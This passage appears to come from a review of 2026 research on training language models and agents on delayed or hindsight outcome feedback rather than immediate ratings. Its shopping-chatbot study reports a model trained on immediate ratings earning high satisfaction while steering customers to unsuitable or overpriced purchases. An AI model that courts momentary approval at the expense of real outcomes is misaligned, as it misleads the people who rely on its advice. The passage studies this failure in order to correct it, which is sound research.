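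In the shopping task, the customer's score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8. After training on immediate ratings, one small model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average customer score of −0.71. After training on ratings given with hindsight, its satisfaction rating was only 0.41, but the customer score was 0.18. When the same small model also served as the world model, in place of a much larger one, the customer score was still 0.12, so a fairly crude simulation was enough here.

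Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a product requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
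|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots seem equally good if you look only at the first row. This is probably the clearest experimental evidence that people can approve work on delivery and miss errors that a later outcome reveals.

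The shopping task was unusually easy to simulate, though, because the outcome depended on a product's listed features and price, which the researchers had written themselves. Nobody has such a list for the effects of legal advice or a change to a company's accounts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. All the customers used in training were simulated, and the participants in the human study were not spending their own money on something they wanted. The human study could also miss silent errors, because people who bought nothing learned nothing further. If a chatbot wrongly talked someone out of a suitable television, it would not have received a worse rating for it.

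A simulation can cover a longer period if the whole environment is artificial. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put agents in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. When an agent failed to deliver a restaurant's full order, the restaurant ordered less over the following weeks. Only 3 of 16 leading models made more profit on average than a simple fixed rule for buying. The researchers examined the agents' notes from 323 runs where customers reacted to shortages. In 21.4 percent of these runs, the agents connected falling orders with their own failed deliveries. In only 3.7 percent of the 323 runs, they both made this connection and protected all their customers within three days.

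Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They took a simulation saved between day 60 and day 85, had the model continue it to the end four times, and rewarded the attempts that made more profit than the original run. All the attempts had the same history and the same later chance events, so any difference in profit came from the model's decisions. This comparison is even cleaner than random assignment, but it is possible only in a simulation.

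On a business it had not seen, the trained model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per run, compared with 5.8 before training, and it lost more than $10,000 in 1 of 12 runs instead of 3. It still lost $4,495 on average, compared with $5,984 before training. The 95 percent interval for that improvement runs from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better, so the training may not have reduced the average loss. The model kept its promises to customers partly by buying expensive emergency stock, which used up its cash.

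Other developers use real user reactions, but mostly quick ones. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the method compares how likely the model was to write each word with how likely it would have been after seeing the complaint, and adjusts the model accordingly. Cursor trains Composer partly on whether users keep its edits. In a test against the previous version, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, according to Jackson and colleagues, who don't give a margin of error. They say Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour, which is long enough to reveal an edit that obviously fails, but not a bug that a customer discovers months later.

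Jin and colleagues tried two ways for an agent to learn from outcomes while it works, without retraining the model. One gives the agent a daily note of its past decisions and how they turned out. The other runs three agents at once and each day uses the decisions of whichever has done best so far. They found that running several agents helped when one had started with a poor plan and stuck to it. Only two of their eight tasks provided this kind of feedback, and in both the outcome was visible within hours.

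*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice, the second time after they have acted on the advice. A user might rate a conversation about a trip, then rate it again when the extension detects a related event such as a booking confirmation. In two weeks, eight people had 182 conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them. When their trust in an answer changed, it mostly fell (p = 0.045), often because they had checked the answer elsewhere. With only eight people, this result is only suggestive, and the researchers did not use the ratings to train a model. At the same rate, about 1,100 people would provide 10,000 second ratings in two weeks, which any company with a popular chatbot could arrange.
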